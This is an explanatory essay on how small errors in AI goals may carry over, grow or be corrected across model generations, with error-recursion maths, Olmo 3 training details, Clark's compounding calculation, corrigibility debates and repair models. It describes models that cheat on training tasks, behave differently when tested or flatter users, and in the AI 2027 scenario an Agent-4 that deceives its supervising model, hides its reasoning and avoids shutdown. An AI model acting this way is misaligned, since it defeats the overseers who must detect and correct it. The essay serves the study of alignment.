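# How small errors in an AI system's goals carry over from one generation to the next

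## How one AI generation shapes the next, and a simple model of error

AI developers increasingly use existing systems to build new ones. A language model already in use writes training material for a later model, grades its answers, and writes part of the software that trains it. Suppose the older model has a slight fault in its goals, such as a tendency to agree with users who are mistaken. That fault can enter the later model in several ways, and then pass to the models after it. Researchers disagree about whether it would grow, fade, stay the same, or be replaced by tendencies produced by the learning process itself. No AI system yet designs and trains its successor without people. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this could come sooner than most institutions expect, and that the rare misalignment in present models "could compound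 as the models build their successors".

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them a little at a time so that the output scores better on some measure. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict each next one. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not yet work as an assistant. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers from other fields, a base model treats an instruction as text to complete, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

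Supervised fine-tuning deals with this by showing the model instructions paired with good responses and training it to imitate them. Preference training then uses comparisons in which people or another model pick the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these choices until it predicts which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimization, which takes less compute, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs. Many developers add a stage in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, and the result determines the reward.

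The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full record of the whole training sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by training on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. The team then fine-tuned the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, on about 2.3 million examples, trained it on 200,000 preference pairs, and finished with reinforcement learning on roughly 105,000 prompts. For the larger of the two model sizes, training the base model took about 47 days and everything after it took about nine. The later training did much to determine how the model behaves, and most of the responses the model learned from at that stage came from other models.

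### Four routes from one model to the next

A generation is one round of training or self-modification whose result helps produce the next system, called the successor. A chain of models linked in this way is a lineage. A model influences its successor through copied weights, the data it generates, the judgments it makes, and the research or code it writes.

The simplest way for one generation to shape the next is for developers to copy its weights. Olmo 3 Think's developers stopped its reinforcement learning after 750 steps. They later continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, so the new model started with everything in the earlier one, including its faults. The extra training changed some of what it inherited. Its score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

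Generated data can link models that share no weights. OLMo 2, the previous model in the series, generated exercises on long documents for Olmo 3. Two models from other developers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated much of the step-by-step reasoning used to fine-tune Olmo 3, so a lineage can cross companies and countries. Before using this material, Ettinger and colleagues filtered out, among other things, responses that mentioned other model developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Such a filter can only remove what is visible in the text, but in subliminal learning a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that shows no sign of it.

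A model can also shape its successor by grading its responses. For open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer, the Olmo team had Alibaba's Qwen3 32B score each response between 0 and 1 and used the score as the reward. A model trained this way moves towards whatever the judge rates highly, even if it is never trained on text the judge wrote.

Research and code are the least direct way one AI generation shapes the next, and perhaps the fastest-growing. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. Claude-based agents also worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling, while two human researchers recovered roughly 23 percent in about a week.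 The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. A bias in such an agent could reach later models through the hypotheses it chooses to test and the bugs it overlooks, without passing through any training text.

How much gets through depends on where each generation starts. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, write the two basic arrangements as a pair of rules, where M(n) is the model at generation n and D(n) its training data:

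Restart: M(n) = finetune(M(0), D(n))

Continued training: M(n) = finetune(M(n−1), D(n))

Under restart, every generation begins from a fresh copy of the same starting model, so only data passes on. Under continued training, the weights also pass on, along with anything in them that the new data doesn't overwrite. Real development mixes the two. For example, Olmo 3 had a newly trained base model and took data from OLMo 2, while Olmo 3.1 Think kept its predecessor's weights.

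### Where an error can enter

A perturbation, meaning a small departure from the intended goal or behaviour, can sit in three different places.

One way an AI generation can shape the next is through the written specification, the text in which developers describe what they want. Anthropic's specification, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), lists several Claude models among its authors, so earlier models helped write the description of the goals. When Anthropic published the text, it explained that Claude also uses it to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and that this material can help train future versions.

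The training signal, meaning the demonstrations, preferences and rewards that change the weights, can also be wrong, even when the specification is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these later training stages, describes the usual case, in which a checking program tests a proxy for the goal and training optimises the proxy. Olmo 3 provides less obvious examples. For the reasoning model's preference pairs, the team took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answer from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without having anyone compare the two. This improved reasoning scores, but presumably also rewarded any other habit that separates the large model from the small one, good or bad. For some programming problems, a model wrote both the solution and the tests. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80 percent of its tests, and deleted the tests it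 failed. When the solution was wrong and the test was right, this deleted a correct test.

Finally, the model learns a goal, which shows in the outcomes its behaviour tends towards, including in situations that training never covered. This goal can differ from the intended one even when the specification and signal are both sound, because several goals may earn the same reward during training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Researchers have to infer the goal from behaviour such as refusal rates and stated preferences, and this evidence is weaker the more a new situation differs from the test.

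The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between shifts in a system's priorities, mistakes that later updates build on, and changes in the criteria for selecting updates. It also notes that model collapse, the loss of quality and diversity when models train repeatedly on model-generated data, need not be a safety failure.

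An error must also be measured from some reference point. Suppose each generation moves by 0.01 in the same direction on some scale, and a safety test raises an alarm at 0.02. If the test compares each model with its predecessor, the alarm never sounds, even after a hundred generations have moved the lineage by 1. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a framework for monitoring models that improve their own work in repeated cycles, avoids this problem by measuring from the initial model. But the initial model may not match the target. If it was off by 0.3, a perfect copy shows no change but is still off by 0.3, and a successor that corrects the error registers as having moved. Drift properly means change over several generations, measured from the original target.

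### A recursion for error

Let e(n) be the error at generation n, measured from that target. The simplest useful account of what happens next is

e(n+1) = g·e(n) + b + noise.

The gain, g, is the factor by which one generation multiplies the error it inherits. The push, b, is new error that every generation adds in the same direction, whatever it inherited. For example, a judge that always favors long answers would push each generation toward longer answers. Noise is new error with no consistent direction, caused by chance, such as which examples ended up in the training set.

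Apply the rule twice, leaving the noise aside, and the error is g²·e(0) + g·b + b. Each further generation multiplies everything so far by g and adds another b, which gives

e(n) = gⁿ·e(0) + b·(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g) + accumulated noise.

At g = 1 the middle term is simply n·b. Ten generations look like this, with one source of error at work in each row:

| Source of error | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
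| Initial error of 1 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 2.59 |
| Push of 0.01 per generation | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Noise of typical size 0.01 per generation | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.052 |

A gain of 0.9 and a gain of 1.1 would be hard to tell apart in a single generation. But after ten generations, the same initial error would be more than seven times larger with a gain of 1.1 than with a gain of 0.9. After fifty, the error would be 0.005 times its initial size with a gain of 0.9 and 117 times with a gain of 1.1.

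The error from push, by contrast, grows by the same amount every generation at g = 1, without limit. At g = 0.9, with a push of 0.01, it can never exceed 0.10, because at that size each generation removes a tenth of the error, which equals the 0.01 it adds. In general, the ceiling for a gain below 1 is b/(1 − g), where b is the push. The effect of the starting error therefore fades when the gain is below 1, but the total error does not fall to zero unless the push is also zero.

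Over many generations, a small, consistent push causes more error than random noise, even when the noise is larger in each generation, because random errors partly cancel out. At g = 1, the typical size of the accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of generations, reaching 0.032 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. A push of the same size per generation would reach 1 after a hundred. If the noise in each generation were five times the size of the push, the accumulated push would still match the accumulated noise after twenty-five generations.

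The gain can vary between generations, in which case the product of the gains determines whether the error grows or shrinks. For example, if a lineage has a gain of 1.1 and an audit every fifth generation removes half of the accumulated error, five generations multiply the error by 1.61 and the audit reduces that factor to 0.81. The lineage is stable because the error shrinks over each five-generation cycle, even though it grows in every generation without an audit.

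Telling gain from push takes some care. If ten successive models all flatter their users, each may have inherited the habit, or each may have learned it afresh from the same biased judge. Gong and colleagues note that similar failures in several descendants do not establish transmission. An experimenter can separate the two by running two lineages under the same procedure and planting an error in only one. The push acts on both lineages, so it cancels when one lineage's error is subtracted from the other's, and the remaining difference reflects the gain. Gain and push can also interact. If developers retrain a biased judge on outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may get worse each round, and the push starts to act like gain.

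All of this holds for small errors. A refusal rate cannot pass 100 percent, so growth at a constant factor must eventually stop. A large error may also be more likely to be corrected than a small one.

### Why one number can mislead

Real models can have several kinds of error at once, such as being too agreeable, too cautious, or careless about permissions. The error is then a list of numbers, and the gain becomes a matrix, a table of how much each kind of error in one generation contributes to each kind in the next. The long run depends on the matrix's spectral radius, roughly its largest growth factor under repeated application. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) applies this approach to several models that learn from one another, and finds that when the spectral radius is below 1, the group settles at a fixed point with finite noise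 around it. When the spectral radius is above 1, almost any starting error eventually grows. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), which studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, gives a two-dimensional example in which one growth factor is above 1 and the system moves away from its fixed point unless it starts on a particular line.

The growth can stay hidden for a long time if someone tracks only the overall size of the error (the square root of the summed squares). Suppose there are ten independent kinds of error. Nine start at 1 and have a gain of 0.9, and the tenth starts at 0.1 and has a gain of 1.1. The overall size falls from 3.0 to about 0.7 over the first seventeen generations, then starts to rise. By generation thirty-six it is larger than at the start, and almost all of it comes from the tenth kind.

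Uneven gains like these appear in the mathematics of models trained on their own output. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, each component of the error shrinks at its own rate. In the simplified equations of *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), repeatedly retraining a code model can amplify one direction faster than all the others.

Measuring each generation separately also can't establish whether errors will grow over many generations, because errors can turn from one kind into another between steps. *Recurrent Amplification and Exact Nonexpansiveness Criteria for Query-Driven Erasure* (2026) demonstrates this in a distant setting, the updating of a model's internal memory. Two sequences of thirty-two steps had identical one-step figures, with a spectral radius of 0.995 at every step, just below the stability threshold of 1. They differed by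 a flip of sign, and over the full cycle one had a growth factor of 1.26 and the other 0.22.

### Four views of what happens

The four main views of real lineages correspond to different guesses about these quantities. The first is that small errors compound, because the gain is at least 1 in some direction that matters or the push never stops, so even a method that is 99.9 percent accurate in each generation fails after enough generations. The second is that developers and their tools remove errors faster than new ones arrive, which keeps the gain below 1 and the push close to zero. The third is that a system capable of protecting its goals passes them on intact, so the gain goes to 1, the push and noise go to zero, and whatever error the system has at that point becomes permanent. The fourth is that repeated learning returns to the learner's own tendencies, so the initial error fades but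 the lineage settles wherever the learner's prior (what it leans towards before it sees any data) pulls it, which may be some way from the target.

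## The view that small errors compound

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, illustrated this view with a calculation in his essay *Automating AI Research*. The essay is mostly about how soon an AI system might train its own successor without human involvement, which he gives about a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028. He also discusses alignment, the fit between a system's goals and the goals its developers intended. He warns that things can go wrong quickly unless the alignment method is completely accurate and there is a theoretical basis for expecting it to stay accurate with smarter systems. He writes that a method that is 99.9 percent accurate becomes 95.12 percent accurate after 50 generations and 60.5 percent after 500. These figures are 0.999 raised to the power of the number of generations, although the last is nearer 60.6 percent.

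Clark's other worries in the same passage suggest that accuracy might not even stay at 99.9 percent. Cheating is sometimes the best way to solve a training task, and training then teaches the model to cheat. Models can often tell when they are being tested, so a model that does well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. As AI systems set more of the research agenda for their own training, the training methods may change in ways that people have no good intuitions about. The systems may also become much smarter than the people or AI systems that supervise them. Clark expects all of these problems to compound. On this stronger version of the view, each generation inherits its predecessor's errors, and the errors also become harder to find.

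Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published a month later, also warns about compounding, and adds that misalignment could grow "more frequent but less understood" until people lose control. Clark wrote the piece with his colleague Marina Favaro, so it is not an independent second opinion. They also describe a hopeful possibility, in which models are aligned enough and good enough at research to find solutions that people haven't, or wise enough to halt development if they can't find any. They don't estimate how likely either outcome is or how fast misalignment would grow.

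Their piece contains some evidence about how well a model catches mistakes. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this kind of review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because human engineers had missed those bugs, but the review would still have missed about two-thirds. Software bugs are also easier to define than faulty goals. Anthropic also uses a Claude model to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and if the judge shares a blind spot with the model it is judging, the resulting errors won't show up in the success rate.

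### How goals shift in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes in much more detail how goals might go wrong over several generations. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has its models do more and more of its research. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, with a slight tendency to flatter people and repeat the company's line. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-3 is misaligned but does not plot against anyone, and it is honest only about things its training can verify. Agent-4 works against the company, and its aims are roughly to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown.

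In this account, most of the error comes from each model's own training rather than from its predecessor. That training mainly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow area where answers can be checked, it can't distinguish honest claims from claims that merely look honest. It therefore produces a similar fault in each model, and a more capable model can do more with that fault. In the simple recursion, this error comes more from push than from gain.

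Supervision by the previous generation also fails. Copies of Agent-3 try to align Agent-4 with OpenBrain's written specification, but they fail for much the same reasons as the human staff did. They can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge won't give up enough performance for safety. Agent-4 also reasons in strings of numbers that Agent-3 can't interpret, and it is good at working out what will look right to Agent-3.

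Kokotajlo and his co-authors present this as one hypothesis and say that researchers have no consensus on what goals such systems would have. They also say that if the models that automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the outlook would be better. The scenario describes a coherent way for errors to compound, but it can't show that this is likely to happen.

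### What the calculation assumes

Clark doesn't define "accurate". It could mean the chance that a generation comes out aligned, in which case a lineage has a 39 percent chance of having failed after 500 generations. Or it could mean the share of alignment that each generation keeps, in which case every lineage will have lost 39 percent of its alignment by then. The arithmetic is the same, but a chance of total failure calls for different precautions than a certain partial loss.

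Either way, the losses get smaller over time. The first 50 generations lose 4.9 percentage points, and the last 50 of the 500 lose 3.1. Each generation adds its own chance or amount of failure, but existing errors don't produce larger ones. So the calculation shows errors accumulating, and the claim that they multiply needs a separate argument.

If accuracy means the chance that a generation is aligned, the calculation also assumes that failures are independent, total and never repaired, and that the failure rate is constant.

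Independence is doubtful because successive generations would probably use similar methods and share their weaknesses. At one extreme, a method has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a flaw that ruins every generation, and otherwise always works. The chance of an unbroken lineage is then 99.9 percent, whether it runs for five generations or 500. At the other extreme, failures never occur twice in the same lineage, and the chance that it is unbroken after 500 generations is 50 percent. Any other pattern with the same failure rate in each generation falls between these limits. Shared weaknesses make failures cluster, which raises the chance above Clark's 61 percent. But they also mean that a single flaw could affect every lineage built with the same method, so a backup lineage would offer little protection.

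Repair also raises the chance that a lineage is still aligned. Without repair, that chance falls towards zero over the generations, however accurate the method, but any steady chance of repair prevents this.

Allowing partial failures can change the result in either direction, depending on the gain, which Clark's calculation leaves out. An error one-thousandth the size of a complete failure stays negligible at a gain of 1, but at 1.02 it becomes a complete failure after about 350 generations.

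The assumption of a constant failure rate matters most, because people who hold this view expect alignment to get harder as systems become more capable. In the table, the failure rate starts at 0.1 percent and changes by 1 percent of its previous value with each generation.

| Failure rate | Chance of no failure after 50 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 percent per generation | 96.1% | 90.5% |
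| Stays constant | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| Rises by 1 percent per generation | 93.8% | Less than one in a million |

After 50 generations the three cases are nearly indistinguishable, so a good record over that many generations would be weak evidence about the next 450. With the falling rate, the chance of no failure never drops below 90 percent, however long the lineage continues. A lineage's chance of never failing stays above zero only if the failure rates of all its future generations add up to a finite total. This supports Clark's demand for a reason to expect a method to keep working on smarter systems, but not his demand for perfect accuracy, since a method that starts imperfect can also last if it improves quickly enough.

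### From generations to years

At six generations a year, 50 generations take just over eight years and 500 take 83 years. At one generation a week, 50 take about a year and 500 take almost ten. With daily updates like Agent-2's, 500 generations would take less than a year and a half.

Anthropic's recent pace is closer to the slow end. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of the company's unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. At that rate, if each model helped produce the next, there would be about nine generations a year, and 50 generations would take about five and a half years.

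More frequent updates do not necessarily mean more risk, however. Splitting one training run into a hundred small updates creates a hundred generations, but it makes failure far more likely only if each update has its own 0.1 percent chance of going wrong. If the risk depends on the total amount of training, or on how much more capable the model becomes, splitting the run lowers the risk of each update and leaves the total risk about the same. Using Clark's percentages to forecast the risk for a given year requires knowing whether the risk depends on the number of updates or on one of these other factors.

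A faster pace does leave less time for checking. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, so people have less time to verify a model before it starts helping to build its successor. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors.)

The most detailed outside evidence on that speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark scores, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did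 not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

These numbers are uncertain. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster, in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

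Faster progress is also different from full automation. Employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's measured progress only doubled. The self-reports may be too high, but part of the gap may come from work that AI does not speed up much. People still direct the research, and McCandlish takes METR's findings to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

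In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

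Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher whose objections appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, doubts that people will drop out of the process soon. He thinks models will take over junior research work but won't be able to form a long-term research agenda. If he is right, people will keep choosing the direction of each generation and will have more chances to notice a fault than Clark allows for in his calculation.

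The calculation depends on how accurately goals pass from one model to the next, and none of this evidence measures that. METR measured the speed of progress on well-specified tasks. Clark's 99.9 percent is an example, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

### A threshold from biology

Clark's calculation follows a single lineage, with no competition between good and bad copies. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out what happens to a population of self-copying molecules when copying errors and competition act together. Suppose a molecule has L parts, and each part has a probability u of being miscopied. The chance that a whole copy is exact, called its fidelity, is

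Q = (1 − u)^L.

Now suppose the correct version makes σ copies for every one that a faulty version makes. Only a fraction Q of its copies are exact, so in each generation the number of correct molecules grows by a factor of σQ relative to the faulty ones. The correct version survives only if

σQ > 1.

With an error rate of 0.001 per part and 500 parts, the fidelity Q is 0.61, so the correct version persists only if its selective advantage σ exceeds 1.65. This limit is called the error threshold. At an advantage of 2, the correct version settles at about 21 percent of the population. At 1.5, it dies out, if we ignore the rare errors that restore it. Longer molecules need a larger advantage. With 1,000 parts, fidelity falls to 0.37 and the advantage must exceed 2.72.

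The 0.61 here matches Clark's result for 500 generations because both come from multiplying 0.999 by itself 500 times. But Eigen's 500 are parts of one molecule, all copied within a single generation, while Clark's are successive generations. If the correct version had no selective advantage, exact copies would make up 61 percent of Eigen's population after one generation, 37 percent after two, and less than 1 percent after ten. With a large enough advantage, the correct version can survive indefinitely even though 39 percent of its copies are faulty in every generation.

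The threshold cannot be calculated for AI, because a neural network has no list of separate parts that training copies independently, and nobody has measured an equivalent of u or L for a model's goals. Developers can train several candidate successors and keep the best, which is a form of selection, but whether this helps depends on what they select for. If an aligned candidate and a misaligned one score equally well, σ is 1, and any copying error puts the lineage below the threshold. If the misaligned candidate scores better, as the dishonest answers in *AI 2027* sometimes do, σ is below 1, and the aligned version would become less common even if copying were perfect.

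## The view that errors are corrected faster than they build up

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave the best-known argument that small errors will shrink. In his essay *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), he calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and fix its faults. Such a system helps its overseers work out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed, leaves them in control of their resources, and tries to make sure that all this continues. Many researchers use the word more narrowly, only for a system that lets people switch it off.

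The argument depends on what a system does when it helps design its successor. Most agents would prefer a successor that shares their own preferences. If such an agent has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it passes the distortion on, and later agents may distort it further. A corrigible agent would instead prefer a successor that shares the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better.

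In Christiano's view, developers only have to get the goal close enough to right that the system helps with correction. Many different starting points then lead to acceptable results. He calls these starting points a basin of attraction, a mathematical term for the set of points from which a process settles into the same end state. He compares a corrigible lineage to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

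In the simple recursion for error, the gain was a fixed number. In a basin it depends on the size of the error. Suppose that an error of 1 is a complete failure and that, purely for illustration,

g = 0.8 + 0.4·e.

The gain is then below 1 for any error smaller than 0.5. An error that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.18 after ten generations and keeps falling, while one that starts at 0.6 passes 1 in the seventh generation.

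Adding error in the same direction every generation makes the basin smaller. If each generation adds an extra 0.01, small errors settle at about 0.06 instead of zero, and the edge of the basin moves from 0.5 to 0.44. If each adds more than 0.025, the basin disappears and every lineage eventually fails. So a biased judge could still ruin a lineage of nearly corrigible systems if it adds error faster than they help remove it.

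### Is correctability stable?

Christiano expects an "act-based" agent, one that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, to be corrigible. It shuts down when the overseer presses the off switch because the overseer wants it to at that moment. He thinks a system can predict that people object to lies without having an accurate model of everything they value. He is much less hopeful about a system that cooperates only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, since even a slight difference in those values would make the system and the overseer adversaries.

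Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders corrigibility as a principle. He wouldn't rely on corrigibility unless people could state it formally and check it themselves. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it could reconsider. He also expects smarter systems to predict their overseers' objections better. That may be true, but even a system that predicts an objection perfectly can still work around it.

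Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued more generally with Yudkowsky and two other co-authors that almost any rational agent has a reason to protect its preferences, because it will achieve less of what it now wants if those preferences change. If so, correctability is an exception, and greater capability tends to undermine it. Christiano answers that act-based agents mostly escape this problem, because the overseer has preferences about whether the agent resists change. Yudkowsky and Soares remain pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers use anything like current methods to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in all capacities.

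Part of the dispute is about which errors the argument covers. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its user wants. Such a system can still be wrong about what the user wants, and his argument works well for that kind of mistake. It works less well for flaws in what the system is trying to do. Suppose training produces a model that accepts every correction except those it expects to hurt its users. The model doesn't regard this exception as a flaw, so it has no reason to report it or to leave it out of its successor. The gain could be below 1 for mistakes about what people want but 1 or more for the exception. Developers might not notice, because corrigibility depends partly on motives, which they can't measure directly.

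Christiano calls the argument a simplification and "not at all formal". He accepts that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned in training does not by itself protect against failures in situations that training didn't cover.

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility a system's only goal. A system that also wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist shutdown until it has finished, and removing the second goal removes that reason. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, thinks an almost corrigible system would help people make it fully corrigible. Unlike Christiano, he does not expect corrigibility to emerge when developers train a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. The proposal remains almost entirely theoretical. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Harms,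 nobody had published a benchmark or a training run that tested it.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano also proposed a training scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, in which each generation helps train the next. He meant it for tasks too hard for people to demonstrate or judge directly.

The scheme starts with a model that can do simple tasks roughly as a person would. In the amplification step, a person works on a harder question with many copies of the model as assistants. To assess a long safety report, for example, she might have one copy check the statistics and another compare the conclusions with the evidence, and then combine their answers. The person and the copies can do more together than any of them could alone, but they are slow and expensive. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to produce the team's answers directly. That model is the assistant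 in the next round:

A(n+1) = Distill(person + many copies of A(n)).

During amplification, the person may divide the question so that no assistant sees a problem visible only in the whole, the person may combine the answers badly, or an assistant may get its part wrong. If a task needs ten correct answers and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the team fails 1 percent of the time. If the new model inherits that failure rate, the next team fails 9.5 percent of the time, and the one after that 63 percent. Distillation adds errors because the new model only approximates the team, and the match may be worst on questions unlike those in its training.

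The team as a whole may also end up with slightly different aims from its members. Christiano argues that a corrigible team will keep trying to correct such drift unless the drift becomes large enough to destroy its corrigibility. Developers could then aim to show that a corrigible model always leads to a corrigible successor, without tracking every small change in values.

Reliability amplification was his name for offsetting the rising failure rate by combining several unreliable copies into a group that fails less often than any one of them. A simple version is a majority vote. If three copies answer each part of a task, and each fails independently 1 percent of the time, at least two fail on the same part only 0.03 percent of the time. A task with ten parts then fails about 0.3 percent of the time, which is lower than the 1 percent failure rate at the start of the round. This, too, creates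 a kind of basin: with three votes and ten parts, the failure rate falls from round to round if it starts below about 3.5 percent and rises if it starts above that.

But copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. If all three copies share a tenth of their failures, the ten-part task fails about 1.2 percent of the time, which is worse than the 1 percent at the start. More votes would barely help, because the shared failures alone account for about 1 percent. Voting also works best on short answers, so someone has to break long work into small decisions first.

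### Release, observe and fix

Developers today mostly correct errors in a simpler way. They release a model, see what goes wrong, and try to fix it in the next one. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, defends this approach in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models."

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, makes the case more strongly in the same article. He thinks alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. This works only if no new model gains a decisive advantage before people can respond. He considers such an advantage unlikely, since new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far advanced smoothly from one to the next.

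Researchers also build "model organisms", models made to show a particular fault under controlled conditions, so that they can test repairs without waiting for the fault to appear in a released model. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values them as a way to test and refine repairs. The Bumpers plan, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, likewise favours trial and error without a deep understanding of alignment, because a definitive solution could take many years and developers may not be able to wait.

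Supporters of iteration also see limits to it. Leike told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, said that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that many things would start to break once models became far more capable than people. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. So iteration's good record comes from a period when people could usually recognise a fault once they saw it.

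Iteration also takes time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* criticises researcher Boaz Barak's plan to keep people in control by gradually improving alignment and AI monitoring. The plan would need a limit on the speed of AI progress, and Mowshowitz writes that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

### Adding repair to the compounding calculation

Clark's calculation gives each generation a 0.001 chance of failure and no chance of recovery. To add repair, let p be the chance that a sound lineage fails in a given generation, r the chance that a failed lineage recovers, and f(n) the share of lineages in a failed state at generation n. Then

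f(n+1) = (1 − r)·f(n) + p·(1 − f(n)).

The first term counts the failed lineages that stay failed, and the second counts the sound ones that fail. In the long run the two flows balance, and the failed share settles at

p / (p + r).

With p at 0.001 and r at 0.05, this is 0.001/0.051, or about 2 percent. The equation has the same form as the earlier recursion for error, with a gain of 0.949 and a push of 0.001. A repair chance of only one in twenty per generation is enough because failure is fifty times less likely than repair.

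| Repair chance per generation | Failed after 50 generations | After 500 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 4.8% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 4.9% | 38% | 91% |
| 0 | 4.9% | 39% | 100% |

As the repair chance falls towards zero, the long-run share of failed lineages approaches 100 percent, but the share takes longer to reach its long-run level. After 50 generations, a repair chance of 0.001 gives almost the same result as no repair, although in the long run it would keep half the lineages sound.

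The long-run failed share depends only on the ratio between the chance of repair and the chance of failure. To hold the share at 2 percent, repair has to be 49 times as likely as failure. If more capable systems failed ten times as often and the chance of repair stayed at 0.05, the failed share would rise to 17 percent. To keep the share constant, the chance of repair would have to rise in proportion to the chance of failure.

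The calculation also assumes that every failure is reversible. Suppose that, in each generation, a failed lineage has a 1 percent chance of causing irreversible harm, in addition to its 5 percent chance of repair. About one failure in six then ends in irreversible harm, and a lineage's chance of causing such harm over 500 generations is nearly 8 percent. The total risk can therefore be substantial even when few lineages are in a failed state at any one time.

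### When repair misses the fault

The formula gives every failure the same chance of repair, but some faults may escape every check. Suppose developers' tests can detect nine-tenths of failures, which have a repair chance of 0.05, and the tests miss the rest. If the two kinds arise independently, about 6.6 percent of lineages have a fault after 500 generations, and about 40 percent after 5,000. Detectable faults stay at just under 2 percent of lineages throughout. Developers who counted only the faults they could find would see a stable, low rate while the hidden ones accumulated.

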